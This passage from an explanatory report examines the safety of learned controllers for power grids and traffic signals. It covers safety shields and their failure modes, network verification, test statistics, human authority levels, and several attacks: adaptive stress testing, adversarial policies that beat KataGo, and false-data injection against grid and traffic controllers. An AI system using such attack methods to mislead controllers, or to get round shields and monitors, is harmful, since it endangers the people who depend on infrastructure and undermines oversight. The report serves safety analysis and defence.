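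Devices such as conflict monitors and interlocks are the strongest layer because they don't depend on the controller's model, data or software. To keep them independent, they should have separate sensors where possible and settings that the controller can't change. But they cover only a few severe hazards. A conflict monitor will not react if drivers on a side street wait ten minutes, and an interlock will not stop a plant from wasting steam. They are also disruptive when they act, so an owner should investigate each activation as a near miss rather than treat it as normal operation.

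### What can still go wrong

A shield can make any controller safe only if the shield's model is right, a safe action always exists and the shield looks far enough ahead.

In the line example, each extra megawatt from the generator adds 0.4 MW to the line. If the true figure is 0.5 because another line is out for maintenance, the 20 MW increase that the shield allows would load the line to 102 MW. A margin helps with errors like this, but not with a danger that the model leaves out. For example, a shield that checks only line loads would not have reacted to the rising voltage in Spain. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists the need for detailed system knowledge as a potential drawback of shields.

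Sometimes no safe action is left. Suppose a storm disconnects a neighbouring line and the flow on this one jumps to 115 MW. The controller can reduce the generator's output by at most 25 MW in one step, which lowers the flow to 105 MW. A shield that blocks every action with a predicted flow above 100 MW would block this reduction too. If the controller then does nothing, the flow stays at 115 MW. A shield therefore needs a separate rule for emergencies, such as choosing the action that leaves the smallest overload.

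*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield that looks one step ahead in Grid2Op and, according to the appendix, replaces a blocked action with no action. After line outages on a 14-substation grid, an unshielded controller kept the grid running for about 50 of 200 steps on average, and a shielded one for 158. The shield blocked about 24 actions per run, but the highest line load averaged 114 per cent of the limit, compared with 121 per cent without the shield. This contradicts the paper's claim that the shield guarantees the limits whatever the controller does. Adding a learned layer that chose from a short list of actions reduced the peak to 85 per cent, and the grid ran for all 200 steps. These figures need confirmation, because the paper is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes and describes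 the shield inconsistently.

A series of allowed actions can also lead to a state from which the controller can't avoid breaking a limit. Suppose a line would carry 108 MW throughout a four-hour evening peak, and a battery near the city can take 8 MW off it for three hours. A shield that checks only the next five minutes approves the battery's use at every step, because the line stays at 100 MW, which is within its limit. After three hours the battery is empty and the line overloads. A power station could have replaced the battery, but it needs two hours to start. To prevent the overload, the shield has to check more than two hours ahead, which requires a demand forecast.

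Frequent intervention by a shield also affects what a controller learns. Suppose a controller in training proposes 30 MW, the shield changes this to 20 MW and the result is good. If the program records the reward against the original proposal, the controller learns that 30 MW was a good choice. For some training methods, one remedy is to record the action the system carried out instead. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a related problem. When a shield replaces an action with a fixed safe one, the result no longer depends on what the controller proposed, so the controller learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a controller can also become dependent on its shield and perform badly without it.

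Other results suggest that a shield need not reduce a controller's performance. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), controllers for small energy sources learned more efficiently with a safety layer than with penalties for voltage violations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations on two simulated navigation tasks, with scores at least as high as those of the unshielded methods. Avoiding all violations required a shield that accurately simulated the consequences of actions. An approximate, learned shield greatly reduced violations but didn't eliminate them.

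The safest course is to train the controller with the same shield it will have in service, and to keep that shield on even if the controller behaves well. Test results should also separate the controller's own choices from the corrected ones. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) tests its trained controllers without human help, because its safety figures from training include actions that people had corrected. Once the controller is in service, the owner should track how often the shield corrects its actions. If the shield corrected 2 actions in every 1,000 in simulation and now corrects 40, the controller is probably facing conditions it didn't train for, even if it hasn't yet broken a limit.

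## Proof, testing and attack: measuring how the controller fails

A shield blocks only the dangerous actions that its model predicts, so the owner still needs to know how often the controller chooses a dangerous one. Engineers can try to prove that a failure is impossible, run many trials and count the failures, or build an opponent that searches for failures. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, but engineers can only prove fairly simple properties. Trials work on any controller, but it takes a huge number of them to show that a failure is very rare. An attack can find a failure that hasn't appeared in years of ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often that failure will occur.

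### Proving limits on a network's output

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. Testing can't do this, because even a single continuous input has infinitely many possible values.

Suppose a tiny network decides how much battery power to hold in reserve. Its input x is the difference between a line's actual flow and the forecast, which can be anything from −10 to 10 MW. It has two neurons,

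a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

and its output is a + b. The grid company wants proof that the reserve never exceeds 15 MW. A verification tool could proceed as follows:

1. It bounds each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 10, so their sum lies between 0 and 20. This doesn't prove the limit.
2. That bound is too loose, because a and b can't both be 10 at once. The tool therefore splits the input range at zero. When x is between 0 and 10, b is 0 and the output is at most 10. When x is between −10 and 0, a is 0 and the output is again at most 10.
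3. Both halves stay below 15 MW, so the limit holds for every input in the range.

Any neuron that can switch on or off within the range may need a split like this, and each split doubles the number of on-off combinations. Verification tools avoid most of this work by enclosing each neuron's response between straight lines, which gives tighter bounds than the first step. They split only where the bounds are still too loose. Mixed-integer solvers use the same strategy, and some tools pass the problem to one.

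The difficulty of proving how a network behaves depends as much on the width of the input range as on the size of the network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 neurons each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN can now handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for tiny changes to one image. Over a wide range, many more neurons can switch on or off, so even a much smaller network may be too hard to verify. The policy network in the signal controller that Kwesiga and colleagues trained has 448 hidden neurons, in layers of 64, 128 and 256. A proof about that network is realistic for a narrow range of traffic conditions, but probably not for every possible combination of queues.

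In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis studied neural networks that classify a power grid's state as secure or insecure, including under the N-1 rule. Their method can find a region around a given state in which the classification provably stays the same, or a nearby state where it changes. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), they and two colleagues examined networks that predict the cheapest way to run the power stations on grids with up to 300 connection points. They proved that these networks could violate limits by up to ten times as much as the worst violation found by ordinary testing. The worst cases lay at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range than the network would meet in use made them less severe.

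A proof also covers only the property the engineer wrote down. A proof that meter errors of up to 2 MW never change the controller's action does not protect against an intruder who changes a reading by 20 MW. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly for this reason.

### Why a running controller is harder to verify

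The power-system networks in those proofs each give one answer about one grid state. A controller's action changes the state it reads next, so a proof about a day of operation has to cover every state the grid could reach after each decision. The bounds tend to get looser with each step. If they are 10 per cent too wide at each five-minute step and the excess compounds, the calculated range is about three times its true width after an hour and ten times after two. The range soon includes a blackout, even if the controller could not cause one.

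Engineers can sometimes avoid this by proving, for example with a control barrier function, that no single step takes the system out of a safe set. Finding such a set and checking all of it is difficult. Dorfer and colleagues put the theoretical maximum number of layouts for their 118-substation grid at 2⁵³², a number with 161 digits.

If the controller also searches before it acts, engineers have to verify a whole program. Each simulation runs the networks and the grid simulator, and the result determines which branch the program explores next. In the tree search example near the beginning, move C's score fell to 0.759 after one simulation, while B's was 0.743. If that simulation had lowered C's average by another 0.02, the program would have tried B next. A search with 250 simulations makes at least 250 such choices, and a proof has to cover every way they could turn out. If the search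 stops at a time limit, its result also depends on how busy the computer is.

No practical method can prove much about a full-sized controller of this kind. Engineers get further by verifying the shield or the backup controller.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row are free of failures is

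(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a controller's failure rate is p per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if a controller has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

The 2022 evaluation of enliteAI's grid controller covered 520 simulated weeks. The controller was far from perfect, but even if a better one got through all 520 weeks without a failure, the test would only show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was below 3/520, or 0.0058 a week. That is about 0.3 a year, or one grid failure every three or four years. Showing that the rate is below one failure a century, or one in 5,200 weeks, takes 3 × 5,200 = 15,600 weeks without a failure. If one of the weeks ends in failure, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the test needs about 24,700 weeks.

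Field trials are much too short to show that a controller rarely fails. Even with no failures, a 35-day trial like Yokogawa's at the chemical plant rules out only failure rates above about one every 12 days.

The main obstacle in simulation is a shortage of different weeks to run, rather than computing time. The enliteAI controller took 53 milliseconds per step on one processor core, so a single core could run the 15,600 weeks (300 years) the test would need in about 19 days. Dorfer and colleagues had 1,662 generated weeks for training and 52 for testing, which together make only 33 years of weather and demand. A program can generate more, but then the result also depends on whether that program produces rare weather as often as the real climate does.

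The 520 weeks are also not independent trials, because they are 52 weeks run ten times each. The ten runs of a week had the same demand and wind and differed only in their line failures. If a week is dangerous because a calm evening coincides with high demand, all ten runs share that danger. Ten clean runs of an easy week give little more evidence than one.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials,

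n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per week, here 10, and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs of the same week. The evaluation doesn't report ρ, but the table gives a rough idea of how much it matters.

| Correlation between runs of the same week | Effective number of trials | Highest failure rate a perfect score would allow (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.3 |
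| 0.1 | 274 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 52 | 3.0 |

Adding more seeds won't solve this problem. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand seeds per week would raise the effective number of trials only from 95 to about 104, whereas doubling the number of weeks would double it.

The formula leaves out other weaknesses. The simulator chose each line failure at random from a fixed list, so the test doesn't measure how the controller handles the loss of any other line. The simulator's errors affect all the weeks. A developer who reports the best of 20 versions is also subject to the optimiser's curse, so the final test needs weeks that the developer has never used.

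### Searching for rare failures

Random trials consist almost entirely of uneventful days. Engineers can use importance sampling to make rare events common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a certain line fails in one week out of 1,000. An engineer simulates 1,000 weeks with the line failing in one week out of ten, and the controller loses the grid in 20 of the weeks with a line failure. Each of those 20 weeks was 100 times too likely, so each counts as 0.01 of a controller failure. The estimate is 20 × 0.01 / 1,000, or one controller failure of this kind in 5,000 weeks. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 weeks would probably have contained none.

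Importance sampling requires the engineer to know which events to make more common. Adaptive stress testing removes that requirement by using reinforcement learning to attack the controller. The controller stays fixed while a second program learns to choose disturbances, such as forecast errors and line failures. This program gets a large reward if the controller fails and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it looks for the most likely way to cause a failure.

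The penalty is usually the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Suppose one route to a blackout needs three independent line failures, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Another needs one such failure and a forecast error with a probability of 1 in 50. The first route has a probability of one in a billion and a score of −20.7. The second has a probability of 1 in 50,000 and a score of −10.8, so the program ranks it higher. Without the penalty, the program would soon return a result engineers already know, that disconnecting everything causes a blackout.

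Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose the disturbances. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The search found simulated encounters in which two aircraft that both had the system still came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation rarely produces such encounters, and each example gave the engineers a specific sequence of events to study.

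The same approach would work for a power grid or a traffic junction, because it needs only a simulator and the ability to run the controller. It finds examples of failure but doesn't measure how often the controller fails. If it finds none, either the controller is good or the search was too weak, and experience with Go shows that these can be hard to tell apart.

### How weak opponents beat KataGo

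KataGo is a free Go program that trains by self-play, as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent, the adversary, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. It used the network in its own tree search to predict KataGo's replies.

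The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another adversary, which lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds and captures the whole ring. This "cyclic attack" also works when KataGo uses search.

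| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo already plays far better than any human at 4,096 simulations. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true value of the last could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. More search still clearly helps, but not enough.

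The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo's networks misevaluate the ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. An operator who relied on a controller's confidence would get almost no warning of such a failure.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team did much better. After studying the adversary's games, he won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone advantage when he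 beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months, but he won the deciding game with solid territorial play, and even he wasn't sure that he could beat it consistently.

### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

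*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions, along with two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The other was a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual networks combine information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested this might be why they misread large rings. The team trained new adversaries against each defence.

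| Defence | Simulations per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. The adversaries differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but it shows that none of them withstood attack. The team also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An adversary that exploited it won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations, although more search made it much less effective.

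The defences did help somewhat. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations against the version with nine rounds of training, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. But an attacker can adapt, usually with a fraction of the computing power that went into the defended program. *Position* describes the same cycle across machine learning, where people build each defence against a known attack and somebody then finds a way around it.

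KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*. Rings of stones are rare in self-play, so KataGo gets little practice with them, and what it learns about other groups of stones doesn't carry over well. There are also a vast number of ring positions, and each adversary settles on one or two that work, so a defence against those leaves KataGo vulnerable to many others.

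More recent work has made progress without solving the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated the two kinds of network layer. In 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original cyclic adversary beat their mixed network 23.9 per cent of the time, compared with 70.4 per cent for a conventional one. Neither network had been trained against the attack, so the gain probably came from better reading of the whole board. But both networks were small and had learned from human games. The study also didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and earlier defences had looked good until researchers ran that test.

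Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in a two-player fighting game. The resulting controllers were harder to exploit than one trained with ordinary PPO, but a newly trained opponent still beat each of them more than half the time. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moment.

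The problem also occurs in games much smaller than Go. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero with perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, where a computer can work out the best move exactly. AlphaZero played well but didn't routinely match perfect play. Adding a more informative training signal brought it much closer, especially in Chomp. A grid company could run a similar test on a part of its network small enough for a program like GridOptions to examine every layout. It could then count how often the controller misses the best one.

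### Does the lesson carry over to infrastructure?

One objection to applying the KataGo result to power grids is that storms don't target a controller's weaknesses. Wang's adversary played huge numbers of games against a copy of KataGo and chose every second move, whereas a storm hits power lines regardless of which ones the controller has left exposed. People had used KataGo for about three years without reporting the cyclic weakness, which suggests that chance alone rarely triggers it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A power grid also has protection relays, operators and perhaps a shield to guard against a controller's mistakes, while KataGo has no comparable safeguards.

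These are good reasons not to treat the adversary's win rates as forecasts for a grid. But a controller can still meet dangerous states by chance, because it makes so many decisions. One that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If one state in a million causes a serious error, one grid will meet such a state about once in ten years, and a hundred grids with the same controller will meet ten a year. Dangerous states tend to cluster, because a storm that disconnects lines also creates unusual layouts, which the controller has practised least.

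KataGo's weakness comes from having little practice with rare positions, and a grid controller likewise gets little practice with states that its own actions and its simulator rarely produce.

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Alexander Pan, who led the study of the blocked on-ramp, and other colleagues trained an attacker against several winning entries from the grid competitions. The attack succeeded both with and without access to the controllers' internals. Training the controllers against attacks made them more robust, but the results in Go suggest that this robustness might not hold against a new attacker. Dorfer and colleagues' test used random line failures, which are a much weaker challenge than a trained attacker.

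Unlike the weather, some opponents adapt to the controller, but they don't break in as an intruder would. A power company that notices how the controller responds to congestion may change its bids to earn more, and a delivery firm may learn which routes get longer green lights. Both can study the controller for years.

The answer therefore depends on the opponent. Against weather and equipment failure, KataGo's defeats are a reason to add adaptive stress testing to random trials, but they don't mean that a controller will fail often. They are much more directly relevant against an intruder or a company with money at stake. In that case, the owner should assume that a determined opponent will find a way to mislead the controller, and should rely on limits that don't depend on the controller. Keeping the controller secret helps only partly. Wang's adversary needed a copy to practise on, but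 the expert's method also worked on programs he had never had access to.

### Manipulated inputs

An intruder may be able to make a controller fail by feeding it false data, without having to defeat its strategy. In *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018), Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Deepjyoti Deka found that small changes to the input data misled a network that classifies electrical disturbances and another that forecasts a building's demand. Neither network controlled anything, but a controller that relied on such a misled forecast would plan for the wrong demand.

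Conventional grid software has a similar weakness. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who knows a grid's layout can falsify measurements in a way the standard check for bad data does not detect. A shield that receives the same false measurements as the controller will approve the controller's bad action. A relay that measures the current itself would still respond.

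Traffic signals that use data from vehicles can also be attacked through that data, because it comes from equipment that the city doesn't own. Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control*, analysed a system sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation. In simulation, false data from a single vehicle could make traffic 23.4 per cent worse than if the city had never installed the system. The system plans signal timings with a conventional optimiser and has no neural network, so replacing a learned controller with a conventional one does not remove the risk.

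Learned signal controllers are vulnerable too. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Ao Qu and colleagues (2021) found in simulation that groups of vehicles could shorten their own journeys by sending false information. The benefit shrank as more vehicles joined, which limits the problem a little. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller would also take its vehicle counts from connected vehicles or cameras, and good results in tests with accurate counts don't show that it would resist false data.

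All these results come from simulation or recorded data, and they don't show how easily an intruder could reach a real control system. Even so, a vendor that has trained its controller against a known attack should let an independent team train a new attack on the finished version, and another after every major update. The owner's contract with the vendor should state how much computing power the team may use, since "no successful attack found" means little without that figure.

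## Deciding how much authority the controller gets

A controller that has passed every test may still fail in a way nobody has seen, so the owner has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. The answer can differ between actions on the same system, mainly because only some leave a person time to think.

### Four levels of authority

| Level | What the operator must see | What the operator must be able to do | Time available |
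|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The options, their predicted effects and the forecast behind them | Ignore the advice and make another plan | Usually hours |
| Proposals for approval | The proposed action, the reason for it and the deadline | Approve, change or reject it | Longer than it takes to understand and check a proposal |
| Automatic action under supervision | Actions under way, alarms, and predicted results next to measured ones | Stop the controller and take over | Too short for approval, but long enough to step in before serious harm |
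| Automatic action without supervision | Records of past actions | Change the limits or withdraw the controller | Possibly seconds |

GridOptions gives advice, while DeepMind's cooling program first gave advice and later acted automatically under supervision. Protection relays act without supervision, but they follow simple rules that engineers can check thoroughly.

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a "last time to decide" for each action, which helps determine how much authority the controller needs. It is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose a line overloads at 18:00 and its relay will disconnect it at 18:20. Redispatch takes 15 minutes to work and a battery takes one, so the last times to decide are 18:05 and 18:19. An operator who needs eight minutes to check a proposal can approve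 using the battery in time, but not redispatch. The grid company would have to let the controller start redispatch without approval or plan it earlier from a forecast.

Human approval of each decision is realistic only if the controller proposes changes occasionally. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and spending three minutes reviewing each one would take more than 14 hours.

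### How Swissgrid automated its balancing energy

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, moved a program called the Optimizer from giving advice to acting automatically in about a year. The program activates balancing energy, the extra production or consumption that Swissgrid buys when supply and demand don't match.

Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* explains the timing. Secondary reserve follows an automatic signal sent every second and reaches full output in five minutes, but its energy is expensive. Tertiary reserve is generally cheaper, but it needs at least 2.5 minutes' notice and then ten minutes to reach full output. To replace secondary energy, someone therefore has to order tertiary energy at least 12.5 minutes before the full amount is needed. The Optimizer forecasts imbalances and market prices, then works out which tertiary energy to activate.

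Suppose the controller forecasts a shortfall of 300 MW and orders 250 MW of tertiary energy. If the forecast is right, secondary reserve has to supply only the remaining 50 MW. If there is no shortfall, secondary reserve has to absorb a surplus of 250 MW. That wastes money and uses up reserve, but the grid stays balanced as long as the reserve is large enough. The task is a good candidate for automation because a separate automatic system corrects moderate errors within minutes.

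The Optimizer began as several master's theses. According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, control-room staff were sceptical of the first version and asked why a machine should suddenly do better than people with decades of experience. They hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room and get the Optimizer used more. The teams then agreed to try full automation, and put it into operation between January and May 2025. The roadmap gives April as the date for the automatic mode, while Swissgrid's job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* gives May.

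An advisory tool that takes time to use is likely to go unused on the busiest days, when it could help most. Automation removed that problem. Operators still check the results regularly, but Steiner gives no error rates or test criteria for the switch to automation, so other grid companies can't base the same decision on his account.

Swissgrid describes the Optimizer as using machine-learning forecasts followed by optimisation, and does not mention reinforcement learning or tree search, so the program is not evidence for AlphaZero's methods either. Its task is also narrow, since it activates energy that other companies have offered and does not reroute power.

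The savings are hard to isolate. Swissgrid (2026) reports that secondary energy activations fell by 22 per cent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, but attributes this only partly to the program, as solar forecasts also improved. Both periods include months when the Optimizer was only advising, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of automatic action from that of advice.

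The Optimizer's effect on costs is similarly hard to isolate. Swissgrid (2026) reports in its annual results that procurement costs, excluding some items, fell from 684.5 million to 462.6 million Swiss francs, and credits both the Optimizer and better procurement processes. Swissinfo puts the Optimizer's saving at €20 million, less than a tenth of that fall. All of these figures come, or appear to come, from Swissgrid itself.

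### Designs for shared control

A European research project, AI4REALNET, is looking for arrangements that fall between advice and full automation. Its partners include the grid companies RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, the Portuguese air traffic service and enliteAI, which built the winning AlphaZero grid controller. The project has a budget of about €4 million and runs until March 2027.

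Mussi and colleagues, many of whom work for these partners, describe how people and programs could share control. On a railway, a program could reschedule trains by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities and the delay at which it steps in. Alternatively, the program and the dispatcher could each propose plans for the other to check. Proposing plans keeps the dispatcher in practice, whereas approving finished plans may not.

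In air traffic control, supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace into smaller sectors so that no controller has too many aircraft. They currently do this without an integrated support tool. An AI program could recommend a split, carry it out after a supervisor agrees, or carry it out and let the supervisor revise it. A supervisor may have an hour or two to prepare for a planned military exercise but only minutes to respond when a colleague falls ill, so the same control room could need to give the program different levels of authority on the same day.

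One design for power grids divides a plan into a goal and the actions that serve it. An operator might see the goal "reduce the load in Region A by 20 per cent", followed by the generators to start and the lines to switch. The operator can reject the goal without studying every action, or accept it and question one of the actions.

There is little evidence so far on how well these designs work. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to the European Union for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. It reports progress on programs and simulators, but no results from trials with operators. *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by Bessa, describes the project's software for grid control rooms, which the partners planned to assemble on a computer at RTE that April.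 Nobody can say which design leads to better decisions until operators have used them under realistic pressure.

### Can a controller warn before it fails?

Supervision would be much easier if the controller warned the operator before it failed. RTE made such warnings part of its 2021 grid competition, and *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot et al., 2022) explains the rules. Each controller could send an alarm naming the region where it expected to fail. An alarm earned credit only if it came during a set window before the blackout, since a late alarm leaves no time to act and a very early one is of little use. Each alarm also used up part of an "attention budget" that refilled slowly, so a controller could not score well by sounding alarms constantly.

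The ranking combined alarm quality with the cost of running the grid, so first place doesn't show how many failures the winner warned of. The competition also used an attention budget in place of a real operator, so it tested whether a warning came at the right time, but not whether a person could have used it to save the grid.

Anyone buying such an alarm should ask for separate figures for missed failures and false alarms. Suppose a controller fails ten times a year, and its alarm catches nine of those failures but also sounds falsely twice a week. That makes 104 false alarms a year, so only 8 per cent of all alarms are real. An operator could reasonably start to ignore them, even though the alarm catches 90 per cent of failures. Bessa lists failure prediction among the functions that AI4REALNET is still developing.

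### How well people supervise

People who use an automated aid often overlook events that it doesn't flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though their instruments showed it was wrong. Trained operators may do better than students, but they also spend far longer with a tool that is nearly always right.

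People can also lose skills when AI does part of their work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Control-room operators face a further difficulty, because they must handle the hardest cases with less practice once the controller takes over the routine ones.

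Sometimes a person has no time to help. The cascade in the Iberian blackout lasted 27 seconds, and even an operator who was watching closely could hardly have understood it in that time, let alone stopped it. Mussi and colleagues accept that it is still an open question how far people can oversee such systems.

However, advice does tend to improve people's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resembled a control room, but the pattern suggests that a person's approval helps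 most when the person knows something the controller doesn't, such as that a crew is working on a line. In Boston, engineers who could see how traffic responded reversed the recommended signal changes at about a third of locations.

Too little trust is also a problem, as Swissgrid found when its staff left the Optimizer unused. Operators should rely on the controller where it is reliable, and they can learn where that is only by seeing its mistakes. An owner can test whether operators catch mistakes by occasionally inserting deliberately bad proposals, which the software would refuse to carry out even if someone approved them. If operators reject 19 out of 20, their approval is a useful safeguard, but if they reject only 8, the owner should rely on the shield instead.

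### Several controllers on one grid

The simplest case is one person supervising one controller. On a real grid, many companies may install their own controllers, and one that works well alone may behave differently alongside others.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated this at the research organisation RAND. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, adapts an existing model in which some companies choose how much power to generate and others choose how much demand to serve. Each company pursues its own payoff, and all of them lose if production and consumption don't match. At each step, the program picks one company at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The probability that it takes action a is

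exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′))

where u is the company's payoff, T sets how strongly it favours the best action, and the sum covers every action it can consider. Companies therefore make occasional mistakes. With T = 1 and two actions whose payoffs differ by 5, a company picks the worse one 0.7 per cent of the time, or about seven times in 1,000 choices.

In the main experiment, having AI meant that a company could consider every possible action, rather than only actions close to its current one. The team gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve companies of each type, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured total welfare, which is the combined payoff of all the companies minus the penalty for any mismatch. The best values were near zero.

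With one AI company of each type, welfare rose slowly and ended at about −15,000 on average. With three, it rose faster and ended at about −16,000. With more, it rose faster still, but a growing number of runs later declined towards a stable level of about −4.5 million. Tapia and colleagues show these declines in charts but don't count them. In one passage, they describe the fast, stable case as having six AI companies of each type, but the chart they cite shows three, so it is unclear how many companies it takes for the declines to begin.

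Their explanation is that wider choice allows bigger mistakes. Suppose a generating company without AI can change its output by at most 5 MW at a time. Companies like this keep the system steady because none of them can move it far, and if one makes a mistake, the next can usually correct it. A company with AI might cut its output by 50 MW, and ten of the restricted companies would then each have to add 5 MW. They act one at a time, and some will make mistakes of their own before the gap closes.

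The team also restricted the AI companies to nearby actions while leaving them their other advantages. Welfare then settled at about −970,000, which avoided the slide to −4.5 million but was far worse than the best results. Limiting the size of each change therefore has a drawback, and the researchers suggest a somewhat looser limit might do better. Three other supposed benefits of AI (acting more often, losing contact less often and choosing the best action more reliably) caused no similar slide when tested separately.

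Several limitations make this unreliable as a forecast. The simulated companies use no learned controller, and a real learned controller might make fewer large mistakes. The team could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and their version fell to the same low level even before they added any difference between companies with and without AI. Welfare in this model does not translate directly into blackouts or money, and the model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures.

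RAND's popular summary says that companies without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by companies with it. The model doesn't represent this confusion, and the working paper treats the companies without AI mainly as a steadying influence. Both publications recommend human oversight, but the simulations include no supervisor who could veto an action. The simulations did test a limit on how far each company can move in one step, so they support that limit more directly than they support oversight.

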